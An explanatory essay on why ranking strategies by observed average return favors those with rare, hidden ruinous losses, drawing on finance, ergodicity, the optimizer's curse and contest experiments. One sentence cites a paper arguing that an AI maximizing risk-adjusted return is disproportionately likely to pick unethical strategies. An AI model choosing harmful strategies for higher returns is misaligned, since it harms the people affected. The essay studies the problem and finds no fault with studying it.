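# Why selecting on observed average performance favors strategies with hidden ruin tails

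## What is a hidden ruin tail, and what does an average leave out?

A hidden ruin tail is a small probability of a loss too large to recover from, in a strategy whose record so far contains no such loss. The idea comes from finance, where a fund can report small, steady gains for years and then lose all its capital in a week. It also applies to an insurer, a driver, a delivery robot, or anything else that people judge by past results. Most people judge by the average result, which doesn't include the rare loss if it hasn't happened yet.

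A *return* is what a strategy gains or loses in one period, as a percentage of the money at stake. For a machine that earns points, the return is the score of one run. The *observed mean* is the average of the recorded returns. The *true mean* is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probability, including those that haven't occurred yet. The *tail* of a distribution is its far end, which contains the rare, extreme outcomes. A distribution with many small gains and a few large losses has *negative skew*. Lottery tickets have *positive skew*, with many small losses and a few huge wins. *Ruin* is a loss so large that the strategy, fund or system cannot continue. A *clean record* is one in which the rare loss has not occurred.

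The simplest strategy with a hidden ruin tail has only two outcomes. In each period it gains *g* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*, regardless of earlier results. Suppose it gains 2% a month with probability 0.99 and loses everything with probability 0.01. Its true mean is 0.99 × 2% − 0.01 × 100%, or +0.98% a month. No month returns 0.98%, because each has a 99% chance of returning more and a 1% chance of ending the strategy.

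### Everyday forms and the "Taleb distribution"

Selling insurance is the clearest example. The seller collects a premium every period and rarely pays out, but some payouts are enormous. Traders do much the same when they sell options that pay the buyer only after an extreme market move.

In *A strategy for hedge funds and dangerous drivers*, the economist John Kay (2003) named the pattern the "Taleb distribution", after the trader and writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who had made it a theme of his book *Fooled by Randomness*. Kay's newspaper column gave the examples of French motorists who overtake on the inside, smokers, and some underwriters in the Lloyd's of London insurance market. These underwriters had insured other syndicates against losses of unprecedented size, and they pointed out that they had collected premiums for many years and paid nothing. Eventually they did have to pay. Taleb's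 own trading, as Kay describes it, had the opposite pattern, with frequent small losses and an occasional large gain.

Running without a safety margin also brings frequent small gains and, rarely, ruin. Kay, in *Tailgaters blight markets and motorways*, prefers the image of a driver who follows the car in front too closely and so arrives a little earlier nearly every time. Most tailgaters never have an accident and a few die in one, so hardly anyone learns from experience that the habit is foolish. Taleb and Sandis (2013), who credit Kay with the term "tailgating" in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, add the example of a builder who cuts corners. The best place for the builder to do this is the foundation, where the inspector is least likely to find it.

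A strategy with negative skew can still be a good one. Selling insurance is an example, because buyers will pay more than the expected loss to be rid of the risk. *Risk Premia* (2014) plots many investment strategies by their skew and their Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. Strategies with more negative skew tend to have higher ratios, and aggregate hedge fund returns fall on the same line. The paper interprets the extra return as payment for bearing the skew. An investor needs to know about the tail to decide whether that payment is enough, and a record without a large loss doesn't show it.

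### Why a clean record overstates the true mean

In a clean record of the two-outcome strategy, every period returned *g*, so the observed mean is *g*. The true mean is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* = *g* − *p*(*g* + *L*), so the record overstates the true mean by *p*(*g* + *L*). In the monthly example, that is 1.02 percentage points, more than half of the observed 2%. The record also understates risk, because its standard deviation is zero while the true figure is about 10% a month.

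A clean record alone is also not enough to tell whether a strategy makes or loses money on average. The true mean is zero when the monthly chance of ruin, *p*, equals *g*/(*g* + *L*), here about 1.96%. A strategy with a 1% monthly chance of ruin makes money on average, while one with a 3% chance loses an average of 1.06% a month. Their records are identical until one of them suffers the loss.

The observed average is still unbiased. Suppose that 100 people each follow the strategy for one month and exactly one of them suffers the loss. Ninety-nine records then overstate the true mean by 1.02 points each, and one understates it by 100.98, so the errors cancel exactly. Anyone who averaged all 100 records would get the right answer. But a chooser normally looks at only one record per strategy, and almost every one of those records is too high.

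Real losses come in many sizes, a case Taleb (2020) analyzes in *What You See and What You Don't See*. He cuts the distribution at the most extreme value in the sample and calculates how much of the true mean lies beyond the cut. That share depends on how fast the probability of extreme values falls off. Taleb uses power laws, in which it falls slowly, at a rate set by the tail exponent (the lower the exponent, the fatter the tail). With an exponent of 1.15, the value behind the "eighty-twenty" rule, his formula puts about half of the mean beyond the most extreme of 100 observations. With an exponent of 2, the hidden share drops to about 9%, and for a bell curve it soon becomes negligible as the sample grows. When the tail is on the left, the sample mean typically overestimates the true mean. Taleb writes that it "necessarily" does, which is too strong, because a record that happens to include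 a giant loss will underestimate it.

Taleb and Sandis calculate that if losses follow that eighty-twenty distribution, more than 90% of observations are better than the true mean. For a negatively skewed lognormal distribution, which is a milder case, the figure is 69% or 84%, depending on how widely the values spread. Someone who watches month by month will therefore mostly see good months. Economists call it a *peso problem* when someone judges returns from a sample that lacks a rare but possible event.

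### Why the true mean can mislead when the loss is final

Suppose the chooser knows the true mean, +0.98% a month, without error. The mean still poorly describes what will happen to an owner. The chance of avoiding the loss for 360 months is 0.99^360, or 2.7%, and half of all owners have lost everything by month 69.

The table changes only the monthly chance of ruin. A clean record shows 2% a month in every row.

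| Monthly chance of ruin | True mean per month | Owners who survive 360 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +1.90% | 69.8% |
| 0.5% | +1.49% | 16.5% |
| 1% | +0.98% | 2.7% |
| 2% | −0.04% | 0.07% |
| 3% | −1.06% | 0.002% |

An average over many owners differs from what one owner experiences because the many can fail separately, while the one has to survive every period in turn. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains this with a casino. If a hundred people gamble on the same day and the 28th goes broke, the 29th still plays, and the average over all hundred fairly measures the casino's edge. If one person gambles day after day and goes broke on day 28, that person can't play on day 29. In the monthly example, the average wealth of everyone who started is about 33 times the original stake after 360 months. The few survivors hold roughly 1,250 times their stake each and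 everyone else holds nothing, so nobody's wealth is close to the average. The average would matter to a group that had agreed to pool its winnings. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue that an expected value is informative only for such a group, or where one person's long-run average approaches the same number. Mathematicians call a process *ergodic* when the long-run average matches the expected value in this way, and a chance of permanent ruin prevents that match.

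Averaging over all the trials a decision covers, rather than over one, sometimes corrects the ranking. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher average per trip, about 89 points against 80. But a destroyed robot earns nothing more, so the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. The direct route's expected total never passes 8,910 points, however long the robot was meant to run.

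When gains compound, the expected wealth of someone who follows the 2% strategy keeps growing by 0.98% a month forever, even as the chance of having any wealth left falls toward zero. Lengthening the horizon therefore never brings the expected value down. Compounding can also make the average misleading without a fatal event. Peters and Gell-Mann consider a fair coin that adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and takes away 40% on tails. The average gain is 5% a toss, but one head and one tail leave the player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the starting sum, so over many tosses nearly every player's wealth shrinks toward zero.

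They conclude that people should rank gambles by growth over time and drop the economic concept of utility. Economists have objected sharply. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory, which averages the subjective value of outcomes instead of the money, makes no assumption about time. They also give an example in which ranking by growth rate leads to an absurd choice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each run for three rounds. The first is certain to divide the money by 1,000 every round, which leaves less than half a cent. The second multiplies the money by ten every round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance each round of wiping out practically everything. The second process has the worse average growth rate because its rare loss is so extreme. Almost anyone would still choose it, because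 it offers a better than 99.9% chance of $10 million.

The example is contrived, but it shows that a chance of ruin is not always enough to settle a decision. The size of the gain and the number of rounds also matter. At the same odds, only about 37% of players would survive 10,000 rounds. Neither camp relies on the plain average of money. Utility theory developed because that average was a bad guide to what people want, and it lets a person count ruin as far worse than the sum lost.

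### The claim about selection

Choosing by observed mean favors strategies with hidden ruin tails. A strategy that earns 1% every month and cannot fail has a higher true mean than the 2% strategy, 1% against 0.98%, and all its owners are still in business after thirty years. But until the disaster comes, the 2% strategy has the higher observed mean, 2% against 1%, so anyone choosing by that measure picks it. How often this happens in practice depends on the other strategies in the pool of candidates.

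Taleb and Sandis assert that companies with hidden risks tend to outperform others in small samples, and Kay asserts that organizations promote people who make steady, small gains until their luck runs out. Both claims are plausible and come from people who know finance, but neither comes with data. Research on investment funds and reinforcement learning can supply some. In *Hedge Fund Wizards*, Foster and Young (2007) call it common to take positions with a high probability of high returns and a low probability of extremely poor ones. Reinforcement learning trains computer systems by rewarding good results. Training produces a *policy*, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and the standard aim is to maximize the expected sum of rewards. Developers can compare the average scores of several policies much as an investor compares funds. The two cases differ because a fund manager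 may know about the tail and profit from hiding it, while a policy earns no fees. Developers can also run a policy many thousands of times before anyone depends on it.

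## How does picking the best observed average pick the dangerous strategy?

A clean record overstates the two-outcome strategy's true mean by *p*(*g* + *L*). The ranking would still be right if every candidate's record were overstated by the same amount, but the record of a safe strategy, meaning one with no chance of ruin, doesn't contain this error. Let *m* be the safe strategy's true mean. On a clean record, the two-outcome strategy looks better whenever *g* is higher than *m*, but it has the higher true mean only when (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* is higher than *m*. Anyone who goes by the recorded average therefore picks the wrong strategy whenever *m* lies between (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* and *g*, a range as wide as the overstatement.

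Suppose a strategy gains 1% a month but has a 1% monthly chance of losing everything. If ruin hasn't yet occurred, its observed average is 1%, which overstates its true mean by 0.01 × (1% + 100%), or 1.01 percentage points. It therefore wrongly beats any rival whose observed average matches a true mean between −0.01% and 1%. If the monthly chance of ruin is only 0.1%, the overstatement is about 0.1 points, and the strategy wrongly beats only rivals between about 0.9% and 1%. The error is large only when ruin is rare enough to be missing from the record but likely enough to lower the true mean substantially.

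### A pool of 100 funds

Suppose an investor is choosing among 100 funds. Ninety are honest, with monthly returns that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 2%. The other ten are ruinous. Each month, a ruinous fund gains 1% with probability 0.99 or loses everything and closes with probability 0.01, so its true mean return is −0.01%.

After 36 months, each ruinous fund has a 69.6% chance (0.99^36) of still having a clean record. About seven of the ten do, and each has an average of exactly 1%. An honest fund's average over 36 months has a standard deviation of 2%/√36, or 0.33 points. To average 1% or more, it has to be at least 1.5 standard deviations above its true mean, which happens 6.7% of the time, or for about six of the ninety. An investor who keeps every fund with an average of at least 1% ends up with about 13, and seven of them are ruinous. The ruinous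 funds' share has risen from 10% of the pool to 54% of the selection.

The investor would have done better picking at random from all the funds still open, which have an average true mean of 0.46% a month, compared with about 0.23% for the selected funds.

The table follows the same pool over longer records. The fund counts are expected numbers, so they include fractions.

| Months | Ruinous funds showing 1% or more | Honest funds showing 1% or more | Ruinous share of these | Chance that the single top fund is ruinous |
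|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.9 | 17.4 | 33.8% | under 0.1% |
| 36 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 53.7% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 69.7% | 9% |
| 120 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 91.5% | 74% |
| 240 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 61% |
| 360 | 0.3 | 0.0001 | over 99.9% | 24% |

The ruinous share of funds above the 1% line keeps rising, while the chance that the best fund is ruinous rises and then falls. A ruinous fund ranks first only if at least one is still open and no honest fund has averaged more than 1%.

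At 36 months the second requirement almost always fails. The luckiest of ninety honest funds will typically show about 1.3%, well above the steady 1% of the ruinous ones. The effect of luck on the average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the record's length, and by about month 98 the luckiest honest fund typically shows just 1%. Ruinous funds keep closing during this time, but a single survivor is enough to take the top place, and the chance that all ten have closed doesn't reach 50% until about month 269. The danger peaks between these dates, around month 155, when the top fund is ruinous 83% of the time. After 30 years a fund still showing 1% is almost certainly ruinous, but three times out of four no such fund is left.

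The reassuring 0.2% at 36 months depends on the artificial assumption that the ruinous funds never vary in an ordinary month. If their ordinary months instead averaged 1% with the same 2% standard deviation as the honest funds, a ruinous fund would be on top about two-thirds of the time at 36 months. The share above the 1% line would fall to about 37%, because half of the surviving ruinous funds would be below it. So the result depends on how noisy each kind of fund is and on selectivity, the share of candidates the investor keeps.

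### The extra risk has to pay in ordinary periods

The ruinous funds rise in the ranking because they earn 1% in ordinary months, while the honest funds average 0.5%. The argument depends on that difference. Suppose the ruinous funds kept their 1% chance of total loss but had the same ordinary months as the honest ones, with a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 2%. The record of a ruinous fund that hadn't yet failed would then look like any honest fund's record. Whatever cutoff the investor used, ruinous funds would make up the same share of the funds above it as of all the funds still open. That share is 7.2% after 36 months and 3.2% after 120, both below the original 10%, because some ruinous funds have closed and the honest ones haven't. Choosing by average would neither favor the ruinous funds nor avoid them. If they earned less than the honest funds in ordinary months, it would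 weed them out before they failed.

Choosing by observed mean favors candidates with more hidden risk only if they also earn more in ordinary periods. Many risks don't meet this condition. Tailgating adds danger but gets a driver there a little earlier, while bad eyesight adds danger without saving any time. Picking the drivers who arrive first would therefore favor tailgating but not bad eyesight.

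Sellers of insurance meet the condition because their ordinary return is the premium, and a bigger risk commands a bigger premium. To break even, a seller who could lose everything has to collect *g* = *pL*/(1 − *p*) in each ordinary period. That is 0.50% a month if the chance of disaster is 0.5%, 1.01% if it is 1%, and 2.04% if it is 2%. All three sellers have a true mean return of zero, but before any disaster occurs, ranking them by observed average return puts the one most likely to be wiped out first.

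Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, described insurers and pension funds that had begun selling guarantees against companies defaulting on their debts. He pointed out that such strategies seem to produce high returns for little risk, and that judging them properly takes far longer than the period over which most managers are evaluated.

Bonds show the same pattern. A bond's yield is an ordinary-period return, roughly what the bond pays if the borrower doesn't default. *Risk Premia* compares indices of American corporate bonds since 1997 and finds average yields of 4.7% a year for the safest grade and 15.5% for the riskiest. Volatility, the usual measure of risk, is about 4% to 5% for every grade except the lowest, where it is 7.3%. Skew is much more negative for the risky grades. An investor who looked only at yield and volatility would have seen little reason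 to avoid most of the lower grades.

Stocks show a similar pattern. In the same paper's data for American shares since 1928, the 5% of days with the largest moves, up or down, wiped out half of what the other 95% had earned. These long records include large losses, so their tails aren't hidden, but they are evidence that returns in ordinary periods are higher where the tail is worse.

The link between risk and ordinary return has exceptions. Trend following, which means buying what has been rising and selling what has been falling, has made money with positive skew, so choosing by average would pick it for good reasons. Anyone applying the argument to a particular pool of candidates therefore has to check first that the link holds there.

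### The optimizer's curse is a different error

The top records in a ranking tend to overstate true performance, even when no strategy risks ruin. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The winner has an estimate at least as high as the truly best option's and a true value no higher than that option's. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error, which is zero on average.

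The average disappointment grows with the number of options. With three equally good options and bell-curve errors, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten options by 1.54. The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error in the original figures for that case. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the corrected average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment falls to 0.07 standard deviations, and the chooser finds the best option 98% of the time.

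In the pool of 100 funds, the highest average among the ninety honest funds is too high by about 2.47 standard deviations, which is 0.82 percentage points after 36 months, 0.45 after 120 and 0.26 after 360. The average of a ruinous fund that has not yet had its loss is too high by 1.01 points at all three dates. More data steadily reduces the error from the optimizer's curse, but the ruinous fund's error stays the same until the month when the loss arrives.

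The two errors also cost the investor different amounts. All ninety honest funds have the same true mean, so an investor who picks the luckiest one will be disappointed but couldn't have picked a better fund. Picking a ruinous fund over an honest one lowers the true mean by 0.51 points a month and eventually loses all the money. *Valuing Winners* (2026) makes this distinction for treatments chosen after randomized experiments. Regret depends on which treatment the decision maker picks, and overestimating that treatment's effect doesn't add to it.

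Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward what the chooser believed beforehand, with noisier estimates pulled further. This makes the hidden-ruin problem worse if applied carelessly. Suppose the investor believes that true monthly means cluster around 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and judges the noise in each record by how much its returns vary. After 36 months, an honest fund showing 1.3% gets marked down to about 0.7%. A ruinous fund has returned exactly 1% every month, so its record seems to have no noise and the investor leaves it at 1%, which moves it ahead of the honest fund.

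The method would work if the investor's prior beliefs included a realistic chance of ruin. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for such an analysis should come from. This is hard to answer here, because the investor can't estimate them from a record that contains no ruin.

### Repeated rounds and reinvestment

Investors usually review their choices every few years, and in the pool of 100 funds, repeated reviews increase the share of ruinous funds among those kept. Suppose the investor looks only at the latest 36 months and again keeps the funds that averaged at least 1%. A ruinous fund has a 70% probability of passing each review, and an honest one has a 6.7% probability. After the second review, about 4.9 ruinous funds and 0.4 honest ones remain, so 92% of the remaining funds are ruinous, compared with 76% if the investor had reviewed the whole six-year record once. After a third review,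 the share is 99%.

Honest funds need fresh luck to pass each review, while ruinous funds pass as long as the disaster doesn't happen. The reviews remove some ruinous funds, but they remove honest ones much faster.

Repeated selection can go wrong even when the candidates don't differ in risk. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, simulated 50 firms, on average half of them skilled at the start, and replaced the worst-performing 10% in every period. Each firm's luck was fixed when it entered. When they drew that luck from a distribution with very long tails, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back toward half. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20, because lasting that long took extreme luck. When luck changed every period, the skilled share kept rising, because each round was a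 new test of skill. Each round is also a new test in the pool of funds, but it tests whether a fund made 1%, and the ruinous funds are more likely to pass.

The optimizer's curse also builds up over repeated rounds. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test. They prove that if all the rewrites are slightly and equally harmful, and each round uses fresh test questions, true performance drifts down while every accepted change appears to be a gain. In their main experiments, which reused the same questions every round, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The bigger test removed most of the error, as expected when the cause is ordinary noise.

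If all 100 funds start with equal sums and only reinvest their own gains, the ruinous funds start with 10% of the money. After 120 months, their expected holdings are about 6% of the expected total, because their true mean return is roughly zero while the honest funds grow.

When investors move money into the funds with the best observed averages, more of it goes to the dangerous ones. Suppose that after 36 months investors withdraw all their money and divide it equally among the funds showing an average return of 1% or more. They can expect to lose about 16% of it to ruin over the next three years. If they had divided it equally among all the funds still open, they could have expected to lose about 2%.

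Investors chase returns. In Rajan's data on American mutual funds, returns above the market bring in a lot of new money, while returns below it drive away much less. A fund therefore tends to be largest after a long run of good months, when a total loss would destroy the most money. A ruinous fund that starts with $10 million earns about $4.3 million in 36 clean months. If that record attracts enough money to bring the fund to $100 million and the loss then arrives, investors lose $100 million, about 23 times what the fund had earned for them.

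A strategy's popularity may even create its ruin tail. *Risk Premia* suggests that when an asset pays a steady income, buyers crowd in and push up the price, creating the danger that they may all rush to sell at once. The paper offers this as an intuition and says direct evidence would be welcome. If the intuition is right, a strategy can be fairly safe when the first investors pick it and dangerous by the time everyone else has bought in because of its record.

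This effect depends on the loss not yet appearing in the record. *Be Water* (2026) reports a simulated evolution of five types of trading strategy that began with equal shares. Two of them made small, steady profits in calm markets but suffered catastrophic losses in strong trends, which occurred periodically. The losses arrived while selection was still going on, and trend following took over almost completely. The pool of 100 funds would produce a similar outcome if its investors waited 30 years before choosing.

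The figures above are the same even if every manager is sincere, though performance fees can give a manager reasons to hide a tail on purpose. A manager with 36 clean months has seen no evidence against their belief that they are good at the job, and other people may then copy them. *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) points out that managers learn mostly from organizations that still exist. This *survivorship bias* can make a risky practice look helpful even if the practice makes no difference across all organizations, including those that failed. In the pool of funds the risky practice is harmful, but someone who set out to learn the business after 36 months would find about seven funds averaging 1% and ninety averaging about 0.5%, and would reasonably want to know what the seven were doing.

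## When does selection favor rare ruin, and when does it favor long shots?

A strategy needs an exceptionally good result to finish first in a large field, and a hidden ruin tail doesn't provide one. The tail slightly improves ordinary results, and the extreme outcomes are all losses. Picking the single best performer should therefore favor long shots, meaning strategies with positive skew, like lottery tickets. This is a serious objection to the claim that selecting on results favors hidden ruin, and it is correct for some selection rules.

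### Finishing first in a large field

*A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March, in which each competing firm's performance follows a bell curve with its own mean and spread. As the number of competitors grows, the firm with the widest spread is increasingly likely to win, whatever its mean. For example, steady firms might average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while erratic firms average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. If one of each competes, the erratic firm wins about a third of the time. With fifty of each, an erratic firm comes first about 90% of the time.

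Past a certain point, a higher score can be evidence of a worse firm, as Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. In the pool of steady and erratic firms, a firm that scores 2 has a 67% chance of being one of the steady, better ones, but a firm that scores 4 has only a 14% chance.

Their own two models are about skill, according to Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*. In one, random noise affects results, and in the other, each success makes the next more likely. Moderately skilled people far outnumber highly skilled ones, so when luck matters enough, lucky people of moderate skill fill the top places.

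Pop charts fit this pattern. Liu's analysis of 8,297 acts on the American charts from 1980 to 2008, reported in *A normative theory of luck*, found that acts with a top-20 hit could expect their next single to reach only 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects. The evidence from wages is disputed. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found that Swedish men's test scores stop rising with pay near the top, but *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds that the relationship steepens there.

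A chooser who has learned this lesson might skip the top performers and take the second best. That is sensible protection against long shots, but it can lead the chooser to a strategy with a hidden risk of ruin, because its clean record looks unusually reliable. In the earlier pool of 100 funds, about six lucky honest funds lead after 36 months, and the ruinous funds come next.

Whether selection favors rare ruin or long shots depends on where the chooser sets the cutoff. The insurance seller described earlier breaks even on average, gaining 1.01% with probability 0.99 and otherwise losing everything. A ticket holder has the opposite bet, losing 1.01% with probability 0.99 and otherwise doubling the money. If the chooser keeps everyone who made any gain in one period, 99% of the sellers pass and 1% of the ticket holders do. If the chooser requires a gain of 2%, no sellers pass, but 1% of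 the ticket holders still do. If the chooser rejects only those who lost everything, 99% of the sellers and all the ticket holders pass.

Picking the top performer works like a cutoff that rises with the number of competitors. With 50 sellers and 50 ticket holders, a ticket holder comes first only 39% of the time, because usually none of them has won. With 500 of each, one comes first more than 99% of the time.

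None of this requires anyone to be dishonest or even to know the rule. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) describes a related problem for an AI that seeks the highest risk-adjusted return. Under mild conditions, the AI is disproportionately likely to pick an unethical strategy unless its objective sufficiently accounts for that risk.

### Contests in which people choose their own risk

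People who know the selection rule can adapt to it. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) models contestants who can each choose any distribution of non-negative scores with the same average, *μ*. Each contestant then draws one score at random from their distribution, and the organizers award prizes by rank. A score of zero corresponds to a fund that has lost all its investors' money.

Since the average is fixed, a contestant can score higher in some cases only by scoring lower in others. Prizes based on rank make some of these trades attractive, because someone who loses narrowly gets no more than someone who loses badly. If only the top score wins, it makes sense to accept low scores in most cases in exchange for a few huge ones. When only the bottom score loses, it makes sense to score slightly above average nearly all the time and accept an occasional disaster.

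In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy, a contestant's expected prize must rise linearly with the score, and this condition determines the exact distribution. If the expected prize rose faster in one range than elsewhere, contestants would shift probability there until the advantage was gone.

Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that a contestant scores below *x*. In a winner-take-all contest with *n* contestants, a score of *x* wins if all the others are lower, so it wins with probability *F*(*x*)^(*n*−1). A score equal to the average, *μ*, must win with the average probability, 1/*n*, so the straight line for the probability of winning reaches 1 at a score of *nμ*. This gives *F*(*x*)^(*n*−1) = *x*/(*nμ*). With four contestants and an average of 9, scores run up to 36, but half of them are below 4.5.

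If only the worst of the four loses, the same reasoning gives 1 − (1 − *F*(*x*))^3 = *x*/12. Half the scores are now between 10.5 and 12, and the other half are spread more thinly from 10.5 down to 0.

For a given number of contestants, these two contests produce the most positive and the most negative skew. When all winners get the same prize, skew is positive if fewer than half of the contestants win, negative if more than half win, and zero if exactly half do.

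Very large contests produce a pattern close to the insurance seller's. Fang and colleagues prove that as a contest grows while the share of winners stays the same, scores gather into clusters. If a share *s* of the contestants win equal prizes, then in the limit each contestant scores *μ*/*s* with probability *s* and zero otherwise. If *μ* is the money invested, a contest that keeps 99% of its contestants leads them to gain 1.01% with probability 0.99 and lose everything with probability 0.01. If it keeps 90%, they gain 11% with probability 0.9 and lose everything with probability 0.1. If it keeps half, they are equally likely to double their money or lose it all.

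When candidates can choose their risk this freely, ruin stays rare only if the selection rule keeps nearly everyone. Stricter rules lead to more gambling, but they also make failures frequent enough to show up in a short record.

A process that keeps nearly everyone at each step can still be very selective in the long run. An employer that dismisses the worst 5% every year retains only 60% of the original group after ten years, yet at each review employees are mainly concerned with staying out of the bottom 5%. Dismissals in the fund industry can be rarer than performance alone would suggest. Fang and Noe (2018) cite a finding in *Less competition, more meritocracy?* that mutual funds replaced only 14% of the managers in the lowest tenth by performance.

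The same industry also rewards top-ranked funds with new money, and Fang, Ke and colleagues predict that managers competing for it will choose positive skew (long shots). Young managers face a risk of dismissal that rises steeply toward the bottom of the ranking, so they are predicted to choose negative skew (rare ruin). A fund manager's preference should therefore depend on which incentive is stronger.

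Fang and Noe study contestants of unequal ability and show that tougher selection makes them take more risk, which weakens the link between ability and success. Beyond a certain number of contestants, adding more has no effect on the expected ability of those selected. They therefore recommend lower bars in some cases, or, for a university with far more applicants than places, approving more applicants than it can admit and choosing among them by lottery. This reduces total gambling, but in the model with equal contestants, once more than half pass, the remaining risk takes the form of occasional large failures.

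### What students did in the laboratory

Fang, Ke and colleagues tested their model in 2023 with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student built a probability distribution by placing 100 markers, worth one percentage point each, on scores from 0 to 50. The markers' scores could total at most 900, which capped the average at 9. The computer then drew a score from each distribution and ranked the members of each group. Groups stayed together for 20 rounds, and members saw one another's scores but not one another's distributions. Students were paid for one randomly chosen round.

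The students took part in one of seven contests. The table gives the skewness coefficient, which is zero for a symmetric distribution.

| Prizes, from worst to best | Predicted skew | Observed skew |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 1.06 | 0.40 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | −1.06 | −0.97 |
| 10, 370 | 0 | −0.16 |
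| 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 0 | −0.42 |

Skew fell steadily across the five four-player contests as the prizes moved from rewarding only the best to punishing only the worst, which matched the main prediction. The gap between the two extremes was 1.37, far more than chance would explain, although two of the differences between neighboring contests were too small to distinguish from noise. Adding two more losers to the two-player contest raised skew from −0.16 to 0.40, also as predicted.

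The model wrongly predicted that tripling the contest, from two players and one winner to six players and three winners, would raise the standard deviation of scores from 5.2 to 6.8. The observed standard deviation was 6.2 with two players and 6.0 with six, a difference that was not statistically significant. Skew also became more negative, though the model predicted no change.

Positive skew was also harder to produce than the theory suggests. Observed skew was below the prediction in six of the seven contests, and only the winner-take-all contest with four players produced clearly positive skew. Even after practice, average skew in that contest was still about 0.41 in the last ten rounds, while it had moved to −1.22 in the contest that punished only the worst performer. The players were students competing for modest sums, so the size of these effects may not carry over to professionals.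 But the results give no reason to think people choose long shots more readily than the model predicts.

### Managers with a job to lose

Managers can also lose their jobs without being ranked. In *Reputation Concerns and Slow-Moving Capital*, Malliaris and Yan (2015) consider fund managers whose investors replace them when their reputation falls below a newcomer's. Managers are either good or bad, and a manager's reputation is the probability investors assign to the manager being good. Each manager picks either "nickel-picking", a strategy with negative skew, or a long shot.

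After one period, investors see the result, work out which strategy produced it, and update the manager's reputation by Bayes' rule. They then keep or replace the manager. The fee is a fixed share of the fund, so a manager who is replaced loses the next period's fee.

In an invented example, a new manager has a 50% chance of being good. Good managers succeed at nickel-picking 95% of the time and bad ones 90%. Good managers succeed at the long shot 30% of the time and bad ones 20%.

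A manager with an average reputation, 50%, loses the job after any failure and keeps it after any success. For a good manager, nickel-picking gives a 95% chance of staying and the long shot only 30%, so a good manager will choose nickel-picking even if its expected return is lower. Malliaris and Yan call the return the manager is willing to give up the *reputation premium*. If funds are expected to earn 5% next period, the premium is 1.05 percentage points of return for each extra percentage point in the chance of keeping the job. This is very high, partly because the model has only two periods and fees are charged on the whole fund.

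A manager with a reputation of 60% prefers the long shot instead. A small loss on the long shot lowers that reputation only to 57%, which is still better than a newcomer's, but a nickel-picking crash lowers it to 43%. A manager at 45% also prefers the long shot, because a nickel-picking success would raise the reputation only to 46%, which is too low to keep the job, while a big win would raise it to 55%. A manager above 67% would keep the job after any single loss, and one below 40% would lose it even after a big win, so both choose the strategy with the higher expected return.

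Investors in this model know which strategy each manager used and how often it crashes, but managers of average standing still prefer negative skew. This preference therefore doesn't require investors to mistake a clean record for a high true mean. Success at nickel-picking is weak evidence of skill. With these numbers, a manager needs 13 successes in a row to make up for one crash, while a single big win more than makes up for a failed long shot.

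Malliaris and Yan argue that most managers are close to average, partly because hedge funds are short-lived and managers are easy to replace. They also point to negative skew in hedge fund indices. But with the numbers above, only managers between about 49% and 53% prefer nickel-picking to protect their jobs. Newcomers start inside that range by definition, but we can't tell from the model alone how many experienced managers remain there.

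The model also has a second equilibrium, in which all managers take the long shot because investors would assume that any who didn't were bad managers. Malliaris and Yan set it aside because it is unstable. If a few managers switched to nickel-picking, investors would see that they were no worse than the rest, and others would follow.

### Which rule favors which skew

The effect of a selection rule depends on whether candidates can respond to it. In a fixed pool, the rule only selects among strategies that already exist. Denrell and colleagues simulated a pool of this kind, in which no firm could change its risk. When candidates choose their own risk, the rule also affects which strategies enter the pool.

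| Selection rule | Candidates choose their risk | Fixed pool, sorted once |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all but the worst | Most negative skew | Little effect until a ruin occurs, then removes the ruined |
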